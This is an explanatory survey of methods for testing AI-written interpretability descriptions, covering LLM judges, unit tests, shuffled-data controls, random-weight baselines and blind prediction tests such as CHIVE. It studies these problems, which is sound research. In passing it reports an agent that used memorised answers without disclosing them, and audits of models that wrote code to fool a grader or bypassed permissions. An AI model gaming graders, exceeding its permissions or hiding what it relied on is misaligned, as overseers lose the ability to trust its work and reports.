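When researchers have built the target themselves, they can ask a language model whether the description matches the true rule. Schwettmann and colleagues tried this on FIND with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated "this function is selective for inputs related to road transportation" as describing the same function as the sentence without the word "road". It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the version with an exception for South America.

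A judge of this kind compares two texts, and an exception may add only a few words to a sentence while changing the output for many inputs. This score therefore penalizes missed exceptions too lightly, and they are one of the most frequent errors on FIND. GPT-4o's grades in Geng and colleagues' experiments may have the same weakness.

A judge could do better by first listing inputs where the two texts disagree. Even then, the method needs a correct reference, and for real targets the reference usually comes from human researchers, whose labels can be wrong.

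### Multiple choice against easy alternatives

Schwettmann and colleagues scored FIND's written descriptions differently, using what they call a unit test. An evaluator, a version of Vicuna-13B trained for the task, reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it. One pair comes from the target function and the other two from other functions of the same type. For a function that maps countries to capitals, the choices might be Germany to Berlin, Germany to Europe, and ruby to red. For a concept function, the choices are three inputs without outputs, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function has ten such questions.

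For string functions, FIND also runs the explainer's code on ten inputs and checks whether the outputs match the target's exactly. The two scores differ widely for the same explainers:

| Explainer | Unit test of the description | Exact match of the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap, since it would score about 0.33 on the unit test and almost nothing on exact matching. But if the evaluator guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, a score of 0.82 would still mean it identified the answer 73% of the time.

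Schwettmann and colleagues call the unit test "more forgiving" of descriptions that are vague or slightly wrong, because the evaluator only has to pick the best of three options. For the function that turns "apple" into "elppb", code that only reverses the word returns "elppa" and fails. An evaluator given the description "reverses the word" can still choose "elppb", because it is much closer to "elppa" than an output in capitals is.

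An explainer may also describe a function correctly but then write faulty code, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.23 doesn't only measure how lenient the unit test is.

The evaluator seems reliable. When given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time for every type of function, and its scores closely followed those of human judges on a sample of concepts and facts. The weakness is that the wrong answers are usually too easy to rule out. The description "transport" is enough to pick "lorry" over "skiing" and "GPU", but it would take "road transport" to reliably pick "lorry" over "ferry" and "train". FIND draws its wrong answers at random from other functions, and only a few of its 140 concepts, such as rail transport and air transport, would supply alternatives that similar.

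A description that omits an exception can pass for the same reason. For the function that returns "undefined" for South American countries, one question might list "Peru to undefined" alongside two facts about gemstones. An evaluator told only that the function maps countries to capitals may still choose Peru, because it is the only country among the options. Functions with exceptions scored slightly higher on the unit test than the plain versions, although the explainers nearly always missed the exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues think the test's leniency explains this.

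The same format could be much stricter, but somebody would have to choose wrong answers that a plausible but mistaken description would also fit. Its designers point out that test questions can target specific behaviours, and they found the format more sensitive to the difference between "transportation" and "road transportation" than a judge comparing two texts was.

### Which metrics detect a wrong description

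Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by damaging correct labels. They started with a list of the inputs that the correct description covers. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of those inputs at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long. A sound metric should score the damaged labels lower than the correct ones.

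They ran both tests on units from vision and language models and on idealised units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in all the tests. The table gives some of the results for real units.

| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
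| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in average output | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation over uniformly sampled inputs, the F1 score, intersection over union, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages), and a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds.

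Most failures came from units that respond rarely. In the earlier list of 1,000 words, "transport" is 99.5% accurate because it is wrong about only five. A description saying that the target never responds would also be 99.5% accurate. Every metric except recall passed the extra labels test on idealised units that responded to more than 10% of inputs, but real units often respond to a much smaller share.

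The two correlation rows use the same formula, so the difference between them comes from the inputs. The choice of inputs also mattered in a second experiment, which measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top and random inputs.

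Random additions only crudely imitate an overly broad description, because real mistakes follow categories. But when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories instead, the results were nearly the same. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, and passing them leaves at least one problem unsolved. The tests assume correct labels for what the description covers, but in most evaluations a person or model supplies those labels by interpreting the description. If the description is "ground transportation vehicles" and the labeller decides that trains don't count, the description's error won't show up in the labels, so no formula can detect it.

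### Human ratings across all inputs

Extending human ratings beyond the top inputs is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people label every image for a single description of a unit in a vision model would cost about $600. Their full comparison would have cost $108,000, which they reduced to $720 with two statistical methods.

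Importance sampling gave the larger saving in labels. Raters mostly see images that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP, a lightweight image model, scores as likely to fit the description. The calculation then weights each image to correct for its chance of selection, so an ordinary image counts for more because it represents many unlabelled ones. The top-and-random method lacks this correction. In the researchers' trials, importance sampling reached similar accuracy to uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels.

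The other method deals with mistakes by raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". That error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 5 images in 1,000 contain the concept, a single rater would correctly accept about 4 images and wrongly accept about 129.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings using Bayes' rule. If an image has a 1% chance of containing the concept before anyone sees it, one "yes" raises that to about 6%, and three "yes" ratings out of three raise it to about 75%. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings to reach the same accuracy. One version replaces the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, which lets a model's priors influence the labels again.

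They used these methods to compare descriptions of units in two vision models. Linear Explanations, which produces weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", scored highest, ahead of recent methods in which a language model writes the description in prose. Part of its advantage may come from the format, because a weighted list can predict how strongly a unit responds, and correlation rewards that. Still, the most readable descriptions didn't score highest when the test covered the full range of inputs.

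### A high score from false statements

A 2026 experiment with natural language autoencoders produced a more extreme mismatch between score and truth. In these autoencoders, one language model describes a target model's internal activations in words, and a second reconstructs the activations from the description. Both models first learn from Claude's guesses about what the target is processing, then train for accurate reconstruction. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, the experimenters replaced these guesses with deliberately false ones. The resulting system still accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version, although Claude Opus 4.8 judged 99.3% of its statements untrue of the text Qwen was reading. It also judged about 92% of the normal version's statements untrue. The false statements may have worked as a code that the second model had learned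 to read, or a few true details, such as the last word of the text, may have carried most of the information. In either case, accurate reconstruction didn't require most of the statements to be true. The experiment doesn't measure how often explainers that see only inputs and outputs are wrong, and such a code is unlikely to develop when the predictor reads ordinary English and hasn't trained together with the explainer. But even then, a predictor can score well by using one correct detail in a description and ignoring the false claims around it.

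## Taking the evidence away: did the description come from the data?

When an explainer reports that a target responds to road transport, it may have learned this from the outputs or guessed it from something else in the prompt. One way to find out is to run a no-evidence control, which means withholding the outputs, asking for a description anyway, and comparing it with the description based on real data.

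### Three versions of the same request

Suppose the target has scored 12 words, and only "bus", "lorry" and "taxi" scored high. In the first version of the request, the explainer gets only the context it would normally be given about the task. This might include the function's name, and a name such as "vehicle_score" would reveal much of the answer. The explainer's reply is its best guess without data.

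In the second version, the explainer also gets the 12 words and the 12 scores, but the researcher has shuffled the scores so they no longer match the words. The prompt still looks like a real record, with the same inputs and the same range of outputs. The third version contains the real record. The researcher sends each request to a fresh copy of the explainer and repeats it several times because a model's answers vary between runs.

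The second version is needed because the choice of inputs can also suggest an answer. A list that contains "bus", "ferry" and "train" suggests transport whatever the scores are. The table gives some possible results.

| Context only | Shuffled outputs | Real outputs | Where the last description probably came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Road transport" | "Road transport" | "Road transport" | Possibly the context alone |
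| No guess | "Transport" | "Road transport" | "Transport" from the list of words, "road" from the outputs |
| No guess | No pattern | "Road transport" | The outputs |
| No guess | "Short words" | "Road transport" | The outputs, although this explainer also finds patterns in noise |

The prompt must allow the explainer to report no pattern. If the prompt requires a description, the explainer will write one for every shuffled record, and the control will reveal little about the explainer's confidence.

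Shuffling a short record can also leave some of the real pattern in place. With three high scores among 12 words, about 13% of shuffles leave at least two of the high scores on road vehicles. A longer record makes this less likely. If the explainer chooses its own queries, the researcher can't shuffle the outputs in advance. Instead, the researcher can answer each query with the target's score for some other input, and give the same answer if the explainer repeats the query.

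### Counting confident descriptions of shuffled data

Running the control on many targets gives an estimate of the explainer's false-positive rate, which is how often it confidently describes a pattern when there is none. Suppose the explainer studies 100 neurons. With real data, it writes confident descriptions for 60 and reports no clear pattern for the rest. With shuffled data, it still writes confident descriptions for 20, so its false-positive rate is about 20%.

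At this rate, at most about 10 of the 60 real descriptions, or one in six, could be about neurons that have no pattern. If 50 neurons had none, the explainer would confidently describe about 10 of them, and it would have to describe all of the other 50 to reach 60. If more than 50 had none, it couldn't reach 60. But 20 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and at 29% the limit would be about 16 of the 60.

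The calculation leaves out descriptions that get a real pattern wrong. If a neuron responds to road transport and the explainer writes "transport", the neuron does have a pattern, so this error doesn't count as a false positive.

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, ran a control of this kind in biology. They gave five language models lists of genes and asked for the function the genes share and a confidence between 0 and 1. They told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if their confidence was zero. Some lists came from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of gene functions, and others contained genes chosen at random. A random list serves the same purpose as a shuffled record of inputs and outputs, because it looks normal but has no shared function to find.

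GPT-4 gave high or medium confidence to 98% of the real gene lists and refused to name 87% of the random ones, a false-positive rate of 13%. The standard statistical method had a similar rate, with at least one significant result for 15% of the random lists. Gemini Pro and Mixtral were falsely confident about random lists, and Llama 2 wasn't significantly less confident about random lists than real ones. Explainers given the same prompt can therefore have very different false-positive rates.

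Hu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 300 lists from laboratory experiments. It named 133 with a confidence of at least 0.8 and refused the rest. If its false-positive rate was 13% here too, then by the same calculation at most about 25 of those 133 names, or 19%, belong to lists without a shared function. The true limit may be lower, because the 13% includes names that GPT-4 gave with less confidence. But a laboratory list may contain a few related genes by chance, which could make GPT-4 more likely to give a false name than it would be for a random list. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates don't apply to current explainers.

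### Observers who had never been in the experiment

Psychologists used a similar comparison in the 1970s to study how people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

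In another experiment, participants learned pairs of words, some chosen to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. These cues raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. People who answered "Tide" when asked for a detergent almost never mentioned the words they had learned. They gave reasons such as "Tide is the best-known detergent" or said that their mother used it.

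Nisbett and Wilson then described the word experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked how likely each cue was to affect the answers. These observers' estimates correlated positively with the participants' reports about themselves. Both had a slightly negative correlation with the cues' real effects.

A further experiment used a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some of the 152 students read a version with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read a version without it. The description made no measurable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it increased the emotional impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same general theories about what influences people, and that those who had read the description weren't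 remembering what had influenced them.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, objected that the similarity between observers and participants confounds the test of participants' access to their own thinking. The two groups can agree because one remembers correctly and the other guesses correctly. The objection is strongest when the reports are true. In the experiments with the word cues and the novel, the measured effects contradicted both groups, and a shared mistake is better evidence than a shared correct answer that both groups' reports came from the same source. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged other possible explanations for some of their results, such as that people in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

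The same reasoning applies to an outside explainer, even though it isn't reporting on itself. If its description matches the guess it makes without the data, and both are wrong in the same way, the description probably came from its prior.

### An agent that had already read the answer

Language models can also have prior knowledge of the specific target, because their training text may include a published description of it. Haklay and colleagues investigated this with their agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, which described the parts of circuits, groups of components inside a language model that together perform one task.

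In the best-known of the six tasks, GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had traced this behaviour to 18 attention heads, components that move information between words, and sorted them into six groups by function. "Name mover" heads, for example, copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The other tasks included forming acronyms, recalling an object's colour and choosing a year later than a given one.

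The agent studied each component separately. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published group descriptions. By this measure, the agent appeared competitive with the human experts, although it usually didn't match them perfectly.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to tell them everything it knew about the circuit for the "Mary" task, without running any experiments. Claude's published answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the correct groups, identifies each by its exact position in the network, and adds two incorrect entries. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

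Claude could recall most of the answers when asked, but the transcripts of its investigations gave little sign of this. It never said that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, and its descriptions contained errors. If the researchers hadn't asked Claude directly what it already knew, they could easily have mistaken the result for successful research.

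Haklay and colleagues asked Claude several times about the circuit that tracks which object is in which box. Claude always answered that it didn't recognise the circuit and couldn't identify the heads. It still guessed that the model links each object to its box, stores the link, looks for the queried box and copies the object to the end. This is close to the published account, but any method of solving the task would need similar steps.

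In the published account, some heads also compute the position of the correct object and pass that position to other heads, which retrieve the object. Claude's published guess doesn't include this more specific step. If a description based on experiments had included it, the step would be better evidence of an investigation than the overall outline.

### Adding noise to the results

An explainer that knows the answer may still use its data. To test this, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled the results that their tools returned for the "Mary" task:

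(1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

The permuted result has the same numbers in a random order. When α is 0, the explainer receives the real results. When α is 1, it receives only permuted ones, as in the no-evidence control. The researchers tested α at 0 and at six values from 0.5 to 1, three times each.

For both the agent and the one-shot version, accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. The fall shows that the explainers weren't simply reciting the published answer, since scrambling the results wouldn't have made recitation less accurate. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues suggest that Claude may have relied on its memory there or recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

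Recovery is plausible. Suppose a head gives 0.85 of its attention to "Mary" and divides the rest equally among the sentence's 13 other words and punctuation marks. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps a weight of about 0.26, while the item that receives the permuted peak has about 0.60. In a single sentence, the head would appear to favour the wrong item. But if each sentence has its own random permutation, the false peak moves around while the smaller peak stays on the recipient's name. An explainer could notice this by comparing several sentences, without any memory of the circuit.

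At α = 0.9, the weight on "Mary" is only about 0.10 and the pattern is much easier to miss, so recovery could also explain why accuracy falls at high noise levels. Running the same test on a circuit Claude didn't know would help separate the explanations. If accuracy stayed flat up to α = 0.7 there too, memory wouldn't be needed to explain the curve.

### When the published description is wrong

Haklay and colleagues also examined some of the disagreements between the agent and the experts, and found that the experts weren't always right. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only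 42% of cases. This is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't describe what the head does most of the time.

They found a similar problem in the task with the boxes, where the published account describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of those heads gave most attention to the correct object at least half the time. One of the other 28 did so in 2% of examples.

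An evaluation that uses inaccurate labels can give an explainer a higher score for remembering a label than for reporting what its experiments show.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no human descriptions. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. They used these measurements to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, the average scores for random groupings ranged from −0.28 to −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so it had found some real structure. But the test scores only the grouping, and an explainer could group heads correctly while describing their function incorrectly.

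### Good scores for a model that has learned nothing

Researchers can also scramble the model being described. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, standard at the time, reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks, in which researchers apply their method to a network with random weights and compare the results with those from the trained network.

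Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract features that are each active only occasionally. Llama 3.1 70B read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activate the feature.

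In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the model received fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell close to chance, so the descriptions of random models captured something about the features.

The descriptions of features in the random models probably often captured a single word. A random network still converts the same word into the same internal signal each time, so a feature can respond to "papers" and nothing else, which makes it easy to describe and predict. In these models, descriptions tended to score worse when a feature responded to a wider variety of words. Only the trained model also had accurate descriptions of features that responded to many different words.

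Some of the published descriptions look like confabulations. For one feature of a random model, the three strongest examples all contain "Stark" (Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark). The explainer described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another feature responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical equipment and sports shoes, and its description begins with people who train others. The random network had never learned the meaning of either word, so the explainer must have supplied it.

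Critics of the result mostly blamed the scoring method. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a single-layer model in 2023 and had also found many single-word features, but couldn't make much sense of the others. Another participant predicted that features from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models.

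Heap and colleagues largely agree. They argue that a high average score can't show that sparse autoencoders find anything beyond what is in a random model, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing more. The paper's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, put more emphasis on the autoencoders than on the scores.

The problem with scores extends beyond random target models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found nearly the same interpretability scores for trained autoencoders (0.90) and versions with random feature directions (0.87). In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

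Shuffling a model's outputs removes their connection to the inputs, so any confident description of the result is unsupported. A random network's outputs still depend on its inputs, so "responds to the word 'papers'" can be a correct description of it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training had taught the model about papers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a random network a low bar, because a description can pass it and still be only one of several that fit the same data.

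### When the first guess was right

If an explainer gives the same description with and without data, the description may still be true, because a careful investigation can confirm a correct first guess. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about people, who they thought could give accurate reports when their general theories happened to be correct.

The two descriptions can therefore agree often even when the explainer uses the data well. If an explainer's first guesses are right for 70 targets out of 100, a perfect investigation would leave those 70 descriptions unchanged. The other 30 are more informative, because good use of the data should change them. This is why researchers build targets that contradict general knowledge, such as SciGame's altered physical laws or FIND's functions with planted exceptions.

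The data can also change a description without making it correct. GPT-4's "ground transportation" description, for example, drew on real outputs but was wrong about trains. To find out whether a description is true, a researcher has to use it to predict outputs that the explainer hasn't seen. A no-description baseline withholds the description from the person or model making those predictions, whereas the no-evidence control withholds the data from the explainer.

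## Testing a description blind

In a blind test, a predictor (a person or another language model) uses the description to predict outputs that neither the predictor nor the explainer has seen. Researchers call a description's usefulness for this purpose its simulatability.

### The procedure

Suppose an explainer has concluded that a target responds to road transport. The researcher freezes the description so that nobody can reword it after seeing a result. Someone else then chooses new inputs, leaving out every word that the explainer queried. Some should be ordinary words, and others should be words for which rival descriptions predict different responses. For instance, "train" fits "land transport" but not "road transport".

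Ordinary words alone would often fail to separate the rival descriptions. About 59% of random samples of 100 words from the earlier list of 1,000 would include none of the five words on which "transport" and "road transport" disagree. Ordinary words and hard cases need separate scores, because hard cases make up a much larger share of the test than of the target's normal inputs.

The researcher runs the target on the new inputs and hides the outputs. Fresh copies of the predictor then predict those outputs under three conditions: with the description, with no description, and with a description of some other target. The third condition is needed because almost any description would imply that the target picks out a topic and ignores most words, and that hint alone could raise the score.

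| Party | Must not see | Bias this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The test inputs | Fitting the description to the test |
| Person choosing the inputs | The target's outputs, and which rival description is the explainer's | Choosing inputs that favour the description |
| Predictor | The explainer's data and reasoning, the target's outputs, and whether the description belongs to this target | Predicting from something other than the description, or trusting it too readily |
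| Judge of any free-text answers | Which predictions used the description | Marking one set more generously |

The description can give away answers. For example, "The model refused because the request was dangerous" reveals to the predictor that the model refused. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore uses only explanations that point to features of the input. A description of a whole target is less likely to reveal answers, unless it lists examples that reappear in the test.

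When the predictors are people, the same person often predicts twice. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw part of an agent's behaviour, predicted its next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. The study's own explanations made them significantly more accurate. Some of that gain may have come from simply having a second attempt. But participants who read two other kinds of explanation also predicted twice and did worse, so the second attempt can't account for the whole gain.

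### A worked example with 100 inputs

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 inputs right without the description and 78 with it. Comparing the two sets input by input gives this table:

| | Right with the description | Wrong with the description |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 64 | 6 |
| **Wrong without it** | 14 | 16 |

Only the 20 inputs on which the result changed can show whether the description helped. If it made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

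p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 inputs. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A useless description would produce a split this uneven about once in nine tests, so the gain isn't yet evidence that the description helps. It isn't evidence that the description is useless either, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points.

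The two totals alone don't determine p. If the predictor had gained eight inputs and lost none, the totals would still be 70 and 78, but p would be 0.008. If the 14-to-6 pattern continued over 200 inputs, giving 28 gains and 12 losses, p would be about 0.017. A researcher would need about 250 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size, with one prediction in five changing. The researcher should set the number in advance, because adding inputs until p drops below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

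Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so the description may not have caused all 20 changes. A second run without the description would show how many changes to expect from this variation alone. This check is essential if the researcher looks only at the 30 inputs that the predictor first got wrong, since the predictor would get some of those right on any second attempt.

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but inputs as similar as "lorry" and "lorries" should count as one test. Likewise, a researcher assessing an explainer across many targets should treat each target as one observation, because a single bad description affects every prediction about its target.

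### An early benchmark with a no-explanation control

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of control to four methods of explaining language models. Two open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, answered yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. GPT-4 predicted how likely each model was to answer yes. The questions came from templates with five blanks, and the test questions contained phrases that hadn't appeared in the examples.

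They also avoided questions with an objectively correct answer. If a target usually gets calculus questions right, a general lesson on calculus will help a predictor anticipate its answers, even though the lesson contains nothing about the target.

For each test question, GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the target's answers. In the control condition, it saw only these examples. In the other conditions, each example also came with an explanation. The test question never had one, so no explanation could reveal its answer. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

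| What accompanied the ten examples | 3-billion-parameter target | 7-billion-parameter target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The target's own stated reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Important words, chosen by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Important words, chosen by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat the control. Results on single topics were mixed. For the smaller target, the contrasting questions reduced the gap on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15. For the larger target, its own stated reasoning increased the gap on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

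A null result like this could mean that the predictor can't use explanations. To check, Mills and colleagues built an artificial target that followed a simple formula. A vague but true explanation of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten human predictors also tried a sample of the main questions. The explanations didn't clearly help them overall either, though some helped on hiring decisions.

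The targets are now old, and each explanation covered a single answer instead of a whole target. No explanation came from an outside explainer that had run its own experiments. The result therefore can't be applied to current explainers, but adding the check with an artificial target would improve any blind test.

### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

CHIVE allows a similar test. It explains a chatbot's unexpected behaviour by making 5 to 15 prompt edits and sampling 30 responses after each. Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations that the independent judge rated at least 8 out of 10, and they took the correct answers from the measured effects of the edits, not from the written explanations.

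Each test item is a claim that a certain edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out claims with changes in between reduces the effect of sampling noise. With 30 responses, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

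A separate model wrote the description of each edit without knowing the result, so the wording couldn't give it away. Filters then removed claims that had a vague mechanism, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or described an effect that didn't recur in a repeat of the experiment. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's internal activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists active features with short labels. The predictor couldn't edit the prompt, because that would have revealed the answer.

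The score, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

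None of the tools beat the baseline. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and with different limits on tool use. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but this didn't help.

A baseline predictor that had only the conversation and its general knowledge of language models scored 0.81. Without that baseline, a score of 0.81 with a tool would have looked like evidence that the tool worked.

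The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

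In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame. The predictor's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.56 to 0.32 after it read the plausible description.

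### Whether the result applies to practical audits

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons the tools may do better there. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas system cards examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer internal representation. Auditors can also concentrate on unusually specific tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

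A tool might detect what a model believed without being able to predict the effect of an edit. Claims in system cards are often about beliefs, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims usually also suggest that the belief affected the model's behavior. For example, "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have attempted the bypass otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence for now.

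The tools had also helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. Training a behaviour into a model can leave traces in its activations that don't appear in the prompt, and these are easy to notice. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it.

Most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so they can't show how much the tool added. *Pando* (2026) raises a similar concern about planted decision rules. If ordinary prompting can elicit a good enough description of the rule, an apparent gain from looking inside the model may only reflect better elicitation.

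Karvonen and colleagues tested four published cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predated the publication, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, an explainer could have supplied most of the tool's suggestions in these four cases from its prior.

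### Explanations that make predictions worse

CHIVE's main test doesn't assess the investigator's written explanations. It couldn't do so fairly, because those explanations cite the same experiments that supply the test's answers. Testing them fairly would require new edits.

Two additional experiments did examine written explanations. In the first, Opus 4.8 read forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A user had added an opinion to each post, and the target's verdict agreed with that opinion. The opinion had made the verdict much more likely in 150 cases and had made little difference in another 150. When the researchers asked why the target had reached each verdict, Opus attributed all 300 to the user's opinion, so half of its explanations were wrong.

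Opus could partly tell the two groups apart when the researchers also asked it whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Opus answered yes for 67% of the first group and 12% of the second. This distinction was missing from the explanations. A "why" question prompts the explainer to name a cause, and the user's opinion was the most obvious one available.

In the second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained targets to explain their own behaviour in the style of CHIVE's reports. They gave the explanations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and compared each predictor's accuracy with its accuracy from the conversation alone. Explanations from untrained targets didn't help, while those from trained targets helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate, because their confident, specific claims about edits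 were often wrong.

A single predictor could therefore have given a misleading result in either direction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares predictions made with and without a model's explanation of its own answer and reports that the explanations do help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because that study used classification decisions about tables of data, while theirs used unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts.

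### Self-checks by the explainer

Some explainers test their own descriptions before reporting them. SAIA, an agent that looks for the visual features a vision model relies on, does this after each round of experiments. A separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind SAIA, reads the description and writes prompts for two sets of images, one that should score high and one that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the vision model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its description and tries again, up to ten times.

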